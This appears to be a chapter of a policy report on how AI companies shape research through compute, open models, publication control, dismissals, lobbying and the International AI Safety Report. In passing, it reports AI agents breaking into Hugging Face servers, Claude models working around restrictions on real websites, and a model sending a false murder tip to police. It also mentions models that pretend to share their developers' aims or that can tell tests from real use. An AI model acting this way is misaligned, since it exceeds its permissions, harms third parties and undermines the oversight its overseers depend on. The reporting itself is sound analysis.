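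An open model of similar ability is less helpful when the question is about a particular product. When GPT-4o began flattering its users, researchers could not have learned why by studying such a model. Most open-weight models also come without the material needed to study their training. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and released fully open-source code for only four.

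The largest open models are also difficult to run. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter takes one byte. An A100 holds at most 80 gigabytes, so loading the model requires 13 of them, more than three times the typical allocation in 2024. A standard machine has eight chips, and 41% of the survey's respondents said their institution's cluster couldn't run a job across several machines. Newer chips hold more, and shared services can help. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes one at Northeastern University, the National Deep Inference Fabric, which will let researchers across the United States examine the internal computations of large models on a public cluster.

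Companies also influence research through the open models they release. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying models of this family more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Academics got a large, well-tested model that they could not have afforded to build. They also spent their time on the kind of model that Google had chosen to release, and some of their findings could help Google improve it. Developers can stop releasing weights at any time, so academics who rely on open models depend on companies' continued goodwill or commercial interest.

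More efficient training helps in a different way. Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers achieved this largely by carefully selecting and cleaning their training data. Khandelwal and colleagues cut the compute needed to train Pythia-1B by almost two-thirds without changing the training recipe.

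Cheaper training doesn't shrink companies' lead in computing power, because they can use the same methods. But that lead doesn't matter to a researcher testing whether a training formula works as well as its reputation suggests, since she only needs enough compute for her own experiment. It does matter for questions about the newest and largest models, because their developers will usually have spent any savings on making them larger.

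### Public supercomputers

Governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union now provide computing power to researchers. All these programmes have much more of it than a typical university but much less than the AI companies.

The NAIRR pilot began in January 2024 and had supported over 800 research projects by September 2026, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the NSF is now turning the pilot into a permanent service, with an operations centre that will receive $35 million over five years. This money is for coordination, a web portal and user support. In January 2026, the federally supported machines available through the pilot had about 1,360 H100-generation chips and many older ones.

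Horizon, a much larger supercomputer at the University of Texas at Austin, is just starting up. TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026) reported in July that Horizon had 4,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs in operation. The NSF is investing over $400 million in the facility. Even if each chip matched four H100s, the machine would have less than 1% of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Most of its early work also seems likely to be in fields other than AI, since the five projects TACC showcased concern galaxies, quantum materials, particle physics, biological molecules and earthquakes.

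In April 2026, Britain's AI Research Resource had about 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol, in a machine called Isambard-AI, and 1,024 Intel chips in Cambridge, according to a written answer to Parliament by the minister Kanishka Narayan (Narayan 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). Cambridge has since introduced a new machine, Zenith, which entered early access in August, according to the university's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. The government plans to expand the programme twentyfold by 2030.

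The smallest British award, described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, is up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months. That is about 417 GPU-days, 15 times the allocation in the example above. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model takes about 256 GPU-days on H100s, so a newcomer could train it once if the British chips are as fast. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project. The largest award is half of what DeepSeek used for V3's final training run, so a British university could train a respectable model. However, the budget for the whole call was 8 million GPU-hours, which OpenAI's computers would use in under five hours.

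Applicants to the British call reviewed each other's proposals, and the organisers planned to choose partly at random among those that passed a quality threshold. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggested a similar method as a defence against industrial selection. But the call favoured projects that use AI for science, in areas such as fusion energy, materials and medicine. It offered no money for staff, and companies could also apply.

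The European Union has more chips. A presentation by Axner (2026) listed 30,324 GPUs in January 2026 in the supercomputers of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys them for the EU and its partner countries, with another 27,104 to come. Many are older than the H100. Scientists can apply throughout the year for six months of computing time under the Joint Undertaking's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025).

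The EU also plans up to seven much larger "AI gigafactories". EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) says industry will lead them and they should open within 18 months of selection. The deadline for part of the tender is now 4 February 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), so some may not open until the second half of 2028. Public bodies will buy computing time on them, and private companies, especially start-ups, will be among the main users. The gigafactories could therefore greatly increase Europe's share of the world's compute but help its universities much less.

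Besiroglu and colleagues recommended using public compute for research that companies are likely to neglect, such as scrutinizing large models independently or building models for tropical diseases and languages with few speakers. Of the American and British schemes, NAIRR comes closest to this. Its priorities include interpretability, security and trust, and its suggested uses include testing existing models. The British call is closer to an industrial strategy, and a study of chatbot addiction would have been hard to fit into it.

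## Dismissals, publication rules and other documented disputes

AI companies can decide what their researchers publish and whom they talk to, and outsiders rarely hear about these decisions. Five disputes since 2020, two at OpenAI and one each at Google, Google DeepMind and Meta, have made some of them public. In each, current or former employees said the company had interfered with research, and the company gave a different explanation.

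### Permission to publish

In 2020, Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. She wrote a paper with colleagues at Google and the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington on the risks of large language models, including the energy used to train them and the prejudices they pick up from text on the internet. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused her conditions. Google said it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her.

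Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told employees that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review one day before the paper's deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said it left out relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient and less biased.

Both sides agree that Google wanted its name off the paper, but they disagree about why. Dean's objections may have been sincere, but authors can usually add missing references in an afternoon, so his complaint better explains a request for revisions than an order to withdraw. Bak-Coleman and colleagues treat the case as settled and leave out Google's account. They write that Google fired Gebru for refusing to retract published work, but the paper had not yet been published. It still came out at a conference in March 2021 and became one of the best-known papers on language models.

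Google DeepMind later tightened its publication rules for researchers in general. Seven current and former scientists described the change to the Financial Times, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI must wait six months before publication, and authors often need to convince several colleagues that a paper deserves to be published, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind said its updated policies would still let teams publish.

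One researcher could not imagine Google releasing the transformer papers today. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it, which helps explain why Google became less willing to share its research. A six-month delay does the public little harm if a paper describes a faster way to train a model, but more if it describes a fault in a model that people already use.

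The scientists also said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's own models performing poorly and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. The claim about OpenAI's models suggests that rival companies may not reliably expose each other's faults. A company may withhold research on a rival's models to avoid prompting the rival to publish similar research in return.

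DeepMind now hires about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who leaves, down from roughly 12, according to figures from the data firm Zeki reported by Fortune (2026). Zeki's researchers suspect that DeepMind's publication rules weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. But 60% of the people who left in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which also have commercial secrets, so the wish to publish is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

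### Research on harm to the public

DeepMind's publication rules serve partly to protect knowledge that would help a competitor build a better model. An estimate of how many jobs AI will eliminate would give a competitor little such help, so a company needs another reason to withhold it.

In 2025, four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative effects on the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team, according to an extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

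OpenAI says it has only expanded the team's scope and that its economists still publish rigorous analysis. After Cunningham left, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote in a memo that OpenAI should build solutions as well as identify problems, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*.

Kwon has a point, since a company whose products put people out of work arguably owes them more than a paper about it. But anyone designing a solution to job losses would want a good estimate of them, so his argument doesn't justify publishing fewer estimates. The claim that OpenAI became more guarded rests mostly on accounts from four anonymous people and a farewell message. A finished paper that the company had refused to release would be much stronger evidence.

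In 2024, Miles Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he was leaving partly to have more freedom to publish, though he also called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work. He had led a team that included economic researchers, and OpenAI disbanded it when he left, according to Fortune (2024).

Four Meta staff members gave Congress internal documents to support an allegation that the company hid research on risks to children who use its apps and virtual reality headsets. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that employees had worried since at least 2017 about children lying about their ages to use headsets designed for older people. The four said Meta had deleted and edited evidence of harm, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children using headsets, to avoid trouble with regulators. Meta replied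 that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

Privacy is a real constraint, because American law restricts what companies may collect about children under 13 without a parent's consent. If a ten-year-old tells a Meta interviewer that a stranger harassed him in a virtual game, the company may have to delete the recording, but it could still note that a child reported harassment and count such reports. An investigator with the original files could therefore test Meta's explanation by checking whether the findings were deleted along with the names.

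The alleged legal advice matters more for the research agenda than the deletions do, because employees can remember or leak a deleted finding, but a study that a lawyer discouraged has no findings to leak. Leaks may also make companies less willing to do such studies. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, released internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers' mental health. A company could conclude from her case that it should publish such research or stop doing it.

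### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI defended firing three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can keep overseeing AI models by reading the reasoning the models write out. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July.

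The dismissals followed a leak inquiry, according to a Wall Street Journal account that ran in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In September, a news site published a story about the design of OpenAI's latest model. Company investigators suspected the three researchers of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who was helping METR, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired all three. They say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the news site.

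The researchers have described the reasons OpenAI gave them in posts, in interviews and in an open letter (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*):

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing |
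| Balesni | Too much contact with outside safety groups | Senior people knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | Repeated access to an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI has denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 October twenty House Democrats asked the company what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why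 sharing it was a firing offence.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. In OpenAI's favour, the company had tolerated considerable open criticism. Korbak had recently posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the post in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, largely sides with the researchers but accepts that a company with good reasons might be unable to share them. In the researchers' favour, OpenAI fired three prominent advocates of outside oversight at once, reportedly for three different reasons, and the researchers say the company never explained the charges in writing.

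The effect on research depends more on what the remaining employees believe than on who is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. If so, some joint projects will never begin, even if OpenAI had a good reason for every dismissal.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their case as a pretext to stop working with METR, but so far it has not. In November the company signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz objects that the new arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

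### Influence on regulation

Companies also try to influence the rules they have to follow, and critics often call this capture too. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the economist George Stigler's classic account, in which an industry acquires regulation and has it designed mainly for its own benefit.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues mapped the methods AI companies use to influence regulation. They drew on earlier research, reports by campaign groups and ten months of weekly discussions of the news to compile a list of 27 "capture mechanisms" in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence on knowledge and public debate.

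The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. It drew 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles from the periods around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act. Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. This left 249 instances of the mechanisms. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, had none.

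Nearly half of the articles also contained at least one argument that the team thought served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

Lobbying appeared in ten of the 25 forum articles but only two of the 75 Reuters articles. "Revolving door" cases, in which people move between public office and companies, appeared in six forum articles and four Reuters articles. The forum articles came from people already looking for capture, so the Reuters set is the better guide to ordinary coverage. But the team selected the Reuters articles for their relevance to AI regulation, so they can't be used to estimate how common these methods are in the industry's dealings with government.

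The coding scheme also counts attempts at influence, whether or not they worked, including lobbying, exaggerating what a product can do and complaining that rules are unfair. An executive who tells Reuters that a rule is too vague may be trying to weaken it, or the rule may really be vague.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether the mechanisms affected regulation, and that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, a stronger conclusion than a count of news reports can support. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, a team member says they cannot establish that attempts at capture cause citizens to lose influence, but thinks the attempts hint at it.

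Companies can also influence regulation without influencing research. A legislator could read every study of chatbots and teenagers and still vote against a bill because a company threatens to build its data centre in another state. The remedies for the two kinds of influence also differ, since a public register of lobbyists' meetings would not reveal an unpublished study.

The two kinds of influence overlap when officials need evidence that companies control. If Meta's lawyers did discourage research on children in virtual reality, a regulator considering a rule on headsets would have found little evidence of harm and might reasonably have done nothing, even without any lobbying from Meta. *Law Proofing the Future* lists information asymmetry among the conditions that make regulatory capture more likely.

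### Bad news that companies published

Companies sometimes publish findings that hurt them. On the day OpenAI defended its dismissals, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Anthropic's Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

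OpenAI has also published a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in and an independent report it commissioned. These disclosures have not satisfied its critics. The House Democrats complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter did not mention warnings that two employees gave executives months before the break-in. California's attorney general sued the company in November. His complaint describes its answers to his subpoenas as a "smattering" of public information, self-serving blog posts and redacted documents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the allegations.

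A disclosure is better evidence of openness when the company could have kept the matter quiet. OpenAI could hardly have hidden an attack on another company's servers indefinitely. But when one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website, the tip was marked as spam, and the police might never have found out where it came from. The police were still unhappy that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. A developer that presents itself as careful may also gain something from admitting such incidents. Still, these cases count against the view that companies always hide bad news.

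The disclosures also differ in subject from some of the disputes. Anthropic and OpenAI reported on what their models did during tests and internal use. The allegations about Meta's child-safety research and OpenAI's economic research concern effects on the public, which are harder to fix and more likely to lead to new rules. These cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the expectation that companies are most open about faults they can easily fix.

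Companies also have legitimate reasons to withhold research. Publishing it could help attackers or expose private conversations from usage records, and the findings may be wrong. One test of such a reason is whether the company also applies it to favorable findings. If privacy prevents a company from publishing a study of teenagers its chatbot harmed, it should also prevent the company from publishing a study of teenagers the chatbot helped, when both rely on the same records.

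Under one of OpenAI's new agreements, the company may ask the evaluator Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. However, it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

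### How many cases stay hidden

Gebru's case alone shows that an AI company can use internal review to demand that a researcher withdraw a paper. The number of known cases is much weaker evidence of how often companies do this, because it also depends on what share of cases leak. The public would learn of five suppressed studies if companies suppressed ten in a year and half leaked, or if they suppressed 500 and 1% leaked.

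Bak-Coleman and colleagues infer from the leaks at Meta and from Gebru's dismissal that technology companies "routinely" detect harm and choose not to disclose it. They may be right, but these examples come from only two companies. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also generalises, describing a pattern in which companies set up safety or ethics teams, lose enthusiasm and gradually cut the teams' funding. Teams that keep their funding and publish freely seldom make the news, so journalists would notice this pattern even if it were unusual.

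Legal agreements bias the record in the other direction. Some Google DeepMind employees in Britain have contracts that forbid them to criticise the company for life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* (2026). An executive told staff in October that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and the company has dropped the lifetime restriction for new hires, but existing contracts have not changed. British law overrides such clauses when a worker reveals a crime, another breach of the law or a danger to health and safety. These exceptions would often not cover a complaint that a manager held back a paper that was awkward for the company.

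A better estimate would require a company's own publication-review records, including those for papers that managers approved. An auditor could then compare how often favourable and unfavourable findings passed review, and how long the reviews took for each. The records would still leave out studies that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

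## How the International AI Safety Report is made and whose evidence it uses

The International AI Safety Report gives governments a review of AI risks that no company commissioned or wrote. But by the report's own marking, about a fifth of the works it cites, and a third of those on cyberattacks, come from AI companies or from teams in which most authors work for one.

### From Bletchley Park to the second edition

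Governments at the November 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI and its risks. The report's first edition came out in January 2025 and an interim update in October, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The second edition followed on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

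The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, according to the think tank IISD. Britain's science department published it, and the Crown owns the copyright. The secretariat consists of nine staff members from the UK AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, and five from Mila, a Quebec research institute that Bengio advises. The AI Security Institute's role is operational support, according to the report's Office of the Chair.

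This arrangement keeps companies away from the budget but gives one government a large role. In a foreword, the British minister Kanishka Narayan writes that the work will build trust and enable adoption, which AI companies also want. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the writers had full discretion over the content and that Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for it. This rule is the main protection against pressure from ministers.

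The 2026 edition uses evidence from before December 2025, so it does not cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026. In an opinion piece about the interim update, members of the report's team argued that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report, according to Transformer. The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 is more recent, and Bengio also co-chairs that panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

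### Writers, advisers and reviewers

Bengio leads a team of 33 writers, most of them at universities, non-profits and think tanks. None lists a large technology company as an employer. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The team then sends a combined draft to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers accept the comments they find appropriate.

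The panel has one nominee each from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN, according to Bengio and colleagues. Australia, for example, nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian government's page on the report. Nominees give technical feedback only, whereas the IPCC's member governments approve the summary of each report line by line. A government that dislikes a sentence in the safety report can have its nominee argue that it is wrong, but can't block publication. In return, no government has to endorse the text, and a disclaimer states that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair or the governments that supported it.

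Eighteen companies reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as IBM, the consultancy Deloitte and much smaller firms such as Australia's Harmony Intelligence. Company staff can catch mistakes about their own systems that nobody outside would notice, but they can also ask for softer wording. The report lists the companies but not their comments, so readers can't tell how many were corrections and how many were requests to soften the text. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' responses. Bengio's team could do the same, although companies might say less if rivals could read their comments.

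Thirty civil society organisations also reviewed the draft, comfortably outnumbering the companies. One is NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry. Five others, including the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, employ people who helped write the report, so their comments are useful but not fully independent of the writers.

The contributor list is also a limited guide to conflicts of interest, because it gives employers but not grants, consulting work or past jobs. It lists David Duvenaud under the University of Toronto, but he also co-wrote four papers that the report's reference list classes as industry work, including Anthropic's *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models*. Dozens of "informal reviewers" appear with no affiliation, among them Allan Dafoe and James Manyika, who have both co-written papers for Google DeepMind. These ties don't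 show that anyone's judgement was biased, and people who have worked with a company may be better at reading its research critically. Readers could decide for themselves if each contributor made a short declaration of such ties.

### The missing American nominee

The panel's 29 countries include China but not the United States, home to most of the large AI companies. IISD describes the panel as drawn from the countries that attended the Bletchley summit, which included the United States. According to equitablefutures in *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, Bengio has confirmed that the US government backed the first edition but declined to back the second. Bengio and colleagues don't explain the absence, and any explanation would be a guess without a statement from the US government.

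equitablefutures presents the decision as a refusal to join an international scientific consensus. This overstates what the other governments did, since they nominated advisers and did not sign up to the findings. The contributors themselves differ on some points.

American researchers contributed to the report despite the absence. At least ten of the 33 writers work at American universities or think tanks. The senior advisers include Daron Acemoglu, who argues that profit can distort innovation, and Thomas Dietterich, who doubted that conference sponsorship gives companies control over research. But the report lost a formal channel to the government best placed to question those companies.

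### One reference in five

Bengio and colleagues mark "industry-affiliated" references with an asterisk. They define these as papers that a for-profit AI company published, or that have more than half of their authors at such a company. The report has 1,451 references in total, according to a summary by the British think tank BISI.

Of the 970 references numbered 1 to 855 and 986 to 1100, 205 (21%) have an asterisk. This sample is two-thirds of the full list and covers all of the first chapter, nearly all of the second, and most of the third chapter's section on risk management practices.

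| Subject | Reference numbers | With an asterisk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| What general-purpose AI is and can do | 1–281 | 92 of 281 | 33% |
| AI-generated content and crime | 282–335 | 4 of 54 | 7% |
| Influence and manipulation | 336–441 | 15 of 106 | 14% |
| Cyberattacks | 442–527 | 28 of 86 | 33% |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 528–601 | 13 of 74 | 18% |
| Reliability | 602–690 | 13 of 89 | 15% |
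| Loss of control | 691–753 | 5 of 63 | 8% |
| Jobs | 754–803 | 3 of 50 | 6% |
| Human autonomy | 804–855 | 2 of 52 | 4% |
| Risk management practices | 986–1100 | 30 of 115 | 26% |

The rows follow the subjects of the cited works, so a reference or two near a boundary may belong in the next row. Each work also keeps the number from its first appearance, so Anthropic's research on models that pretend to share their developers' aims, for example, falls under influence and manipulation, although it bears more directly on loss of control. The 8% for loss of control therefore probably understates how much that section relies on companies.

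The start of the reference list is unrepresentative. Of references 1 to 56, 33 (59%) have an asterisk, but 31 of those 33 belong to a table of example systems, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a developer's own documentation is the natural source for describing its product. Of the 88 references from 140 to 227, which mostly concern what models can do and how they may improve, 27 (31%) have an asterisk.

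Dependence on companies matters more for cyberattacks, because a developer can see hackers using its model, while outsiders usually see only the attack. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies for their finding that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations. Five of the 28 references with an asterisk are broad threat reports from security firms such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet. The same asterisk marks sources from security firms and model developers, though their incentives may differ. Security firms sell protection, so they gain if readers think the threat is large, while a model developer may prefer it to look manageable.

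Company work is scarcest in the sections on jobs and human autonomy. The autonomy section covers loneliness, overreliance on AI and the loss of skills, which are close to the topics that Chalkidis and Søgaard found almost absent from AI conferences. The report's writers looked for evidence in other fields, and cite a medical journal study by Budzyń and colleagues on whether doctors get worse at colonoscopies after working with AI. They also cite psychological research, published more than 20 years before ChatGPT's release, on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. These citations are the clearest sign that a review can partly make up for a narrow research agenda, because the writers weren't limited to the questions AI researchers had chosen.

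It's hard to say whether 21% is a lot. Klinger and colleagues found that companies accounted for less than 20% of participation in AI research up to 2020, which suggests the writers did not favour company work. But the comparison is loose, because the report also cites economics, medicine and philosophy, where AI companies publish little.

A count of references also treats a link to a product page and the main source for a finding as equals. Bengio and colleagues open with seven key developments since the first edition, and three of them concern things that companies tested, observed or wrote:

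- Several companies added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
- Companies' security analyses showed hackers using AI.
- Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models.

Anyone can check the last of these by looking at the documents, but readers depend much more on the companies' own accounts for the other two.

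### Papers without an asterisk

Some of the best-known company papers have no asterisk. They include *Attention Is All You Need*, in which Google researchers introduced the transformer, and a paper describing PaLM-E, a Google model for controlling robots. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 Anthropic paper, has no asterisk either. The reference list names 18 of its authors, and 14 of them also appear on another Anthropic paper from the same year that does have an asterisk.

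The omissions seem to depend on where a paper appeared. Of the 175 works with an asterisk among the first 855 references, the list gives a journal for only one. The rest are company documents, web pages and preprints. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model has an asterisk as a preprint but not as an article in *Nature*, and the papers from Google and Anthropic all appear in the list as conference papers. Whoever assigned the asterisks may have gone mainly by publisher and looked less closely at who wrote peer-reviewed work, although the stated rule makes no exception for peer review.

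Other cases look like mistakes. Two documents have no asterisk even though the list names Anthropic and OpenAI as their publishers. A survey on deepfakes by researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, a public body, has one.

If another 20 of the first 855 references deserved an asterisk, the share with one would rise only from 20% to 23%. But the references missing one include some of the work that shaped the field most, such as the paper that introduced the transformer, which readers relying on the asterisks would take for university research.

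The rule would miss some company involvement even if the team applied it perfectly. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-Being on ChatGPT* (2025) studied emotional reliance on the chatbot using OpenAI's records. Seven of its 11 authors worked at MIT and four at OpenAI, so it correctly has no asterisk, even though the study could not have happened without OpenAI's agreement. Bosten and Kleinberg's method, which counts every paper with at least one company author, would have included it.

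Funding doesn't count under the rule, so a professor's paper looks the same in the reference list whether a public agency or Google paid for it. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the non-profit Epoch AI, but the reference to it has no asterisk. Two documents from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, have none either.

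The asterisks wouldn't show industrial selection either. The researchers in the earlier example with methods A and B didn't work for the company, so none of their papers would have an asterisk.

### What developers know and what nobody knows

Bengio and colleagues treat information asymmetry as an institutional obstacle to managing AI risks. Developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves, and the pace of development can push them to prioritize speed over risk management. Outside teams that test models for weaknesses often have limited access, so they are more likely to miss faults. Before a release, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and there is no established way for anyone else to check that decision.

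The report also describes things that even developers don't know. New capabilities sometimes appear unpredictably, and the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. Pre-release tests don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability.

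The two kinds of ignorance need different remedies. If a law made a company hand over its usage records, a regulator could find out how many people talk to a chatbot for six hours a day. The same law would do much less to show whether a model behaves well only because it detects signs of a test, since the company may not know either. Finding out takes new research, some of which requires access to the model itself.

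Information asymmetry also affects the review process. Suppose a draft says there is little evidence that a certain kind of chatbot makes people lonelier, but a company reviewer has seen an unpublished internal study that found it does. The published description of the process includes no requirement to mention the study. The reviewer could correct every factual error in the draft and still leave the writers misled about the evidence.

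### The evidence dilemma

AI systems change faster than evidence about their effects arrives. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" and offer the report as a way to ease it. Xinhua reports that the UN panel gives a similar warning, that clear evidence may come too late to act on.

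A simple calculation shows how a review can help. Suppose a safeguard would cost $1 billion and prevent $10 billion of harm if a certain risk is real. Leaving aside the value of waiting to learn more, the safeguard is worth its cost if

*p* × $10 billion > $1 billion,

where *p* is the probability that the risk is real. The government should therefore act if *p* is above 10%. If the available studies seem to support anything from 2% to 30%, they don't settle the matter. A review might find that the studies behind the low estimates used outdated models, and narrow the range to between 12% and 30%. The government would then have a good case for acting, although nobody has run a new experiment.

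If the low estimates turn out to be as sound as the high ones, the range stays wide until somebody produces better data. Some questions take years to answer whoever does the study, such as whether people who rely on AI at work lose their skills. Other delays occur because companies hold the evidence. A university team that wants to know whether a model update made users more dependent may need a year to recruit volunteers and follow them, while the developer could check its records within weeks. The evidence dilemma is therefore partly a result of companies' decisions about access, and governments could ease that part by changing the rules.

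The dilemma doesn't favour either side in arguments over regulation. Someone who wants strict rules can point to the danger of waiting, and a company that wants none can point to the lack of conclusive evidence, even if it is withholding evidence itself. Bengio and colleagues don't recommend which mistake to risk. Bengio has been less neutral in interviews, telling Transformer that AI is advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks and that it is now up to policymakers to act.

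The strength of the evidence varies a lot between risks. Bengio and colleagues consider it robust for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in cybersecurity. For risks that depend on future capabilities, they rely more on laboratory studies, modelling exercises and theory. Early evidence on jobs showed no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for younger workers in occupations such as writing. A policymaker who wants to act only on well-documented harms can use the report to identify them.

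### Why the second edition covers less

The second edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first covered, to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio writes in his foreword that the change followed extensive consultation. He argues that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the UN panel. Bengio and colleagues add that the declaration from the Bletchley summit drew particular attention to risks at the frontier.

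Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the same declaration also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The original mandate therefore allowed the narrower scope but didn't require it.

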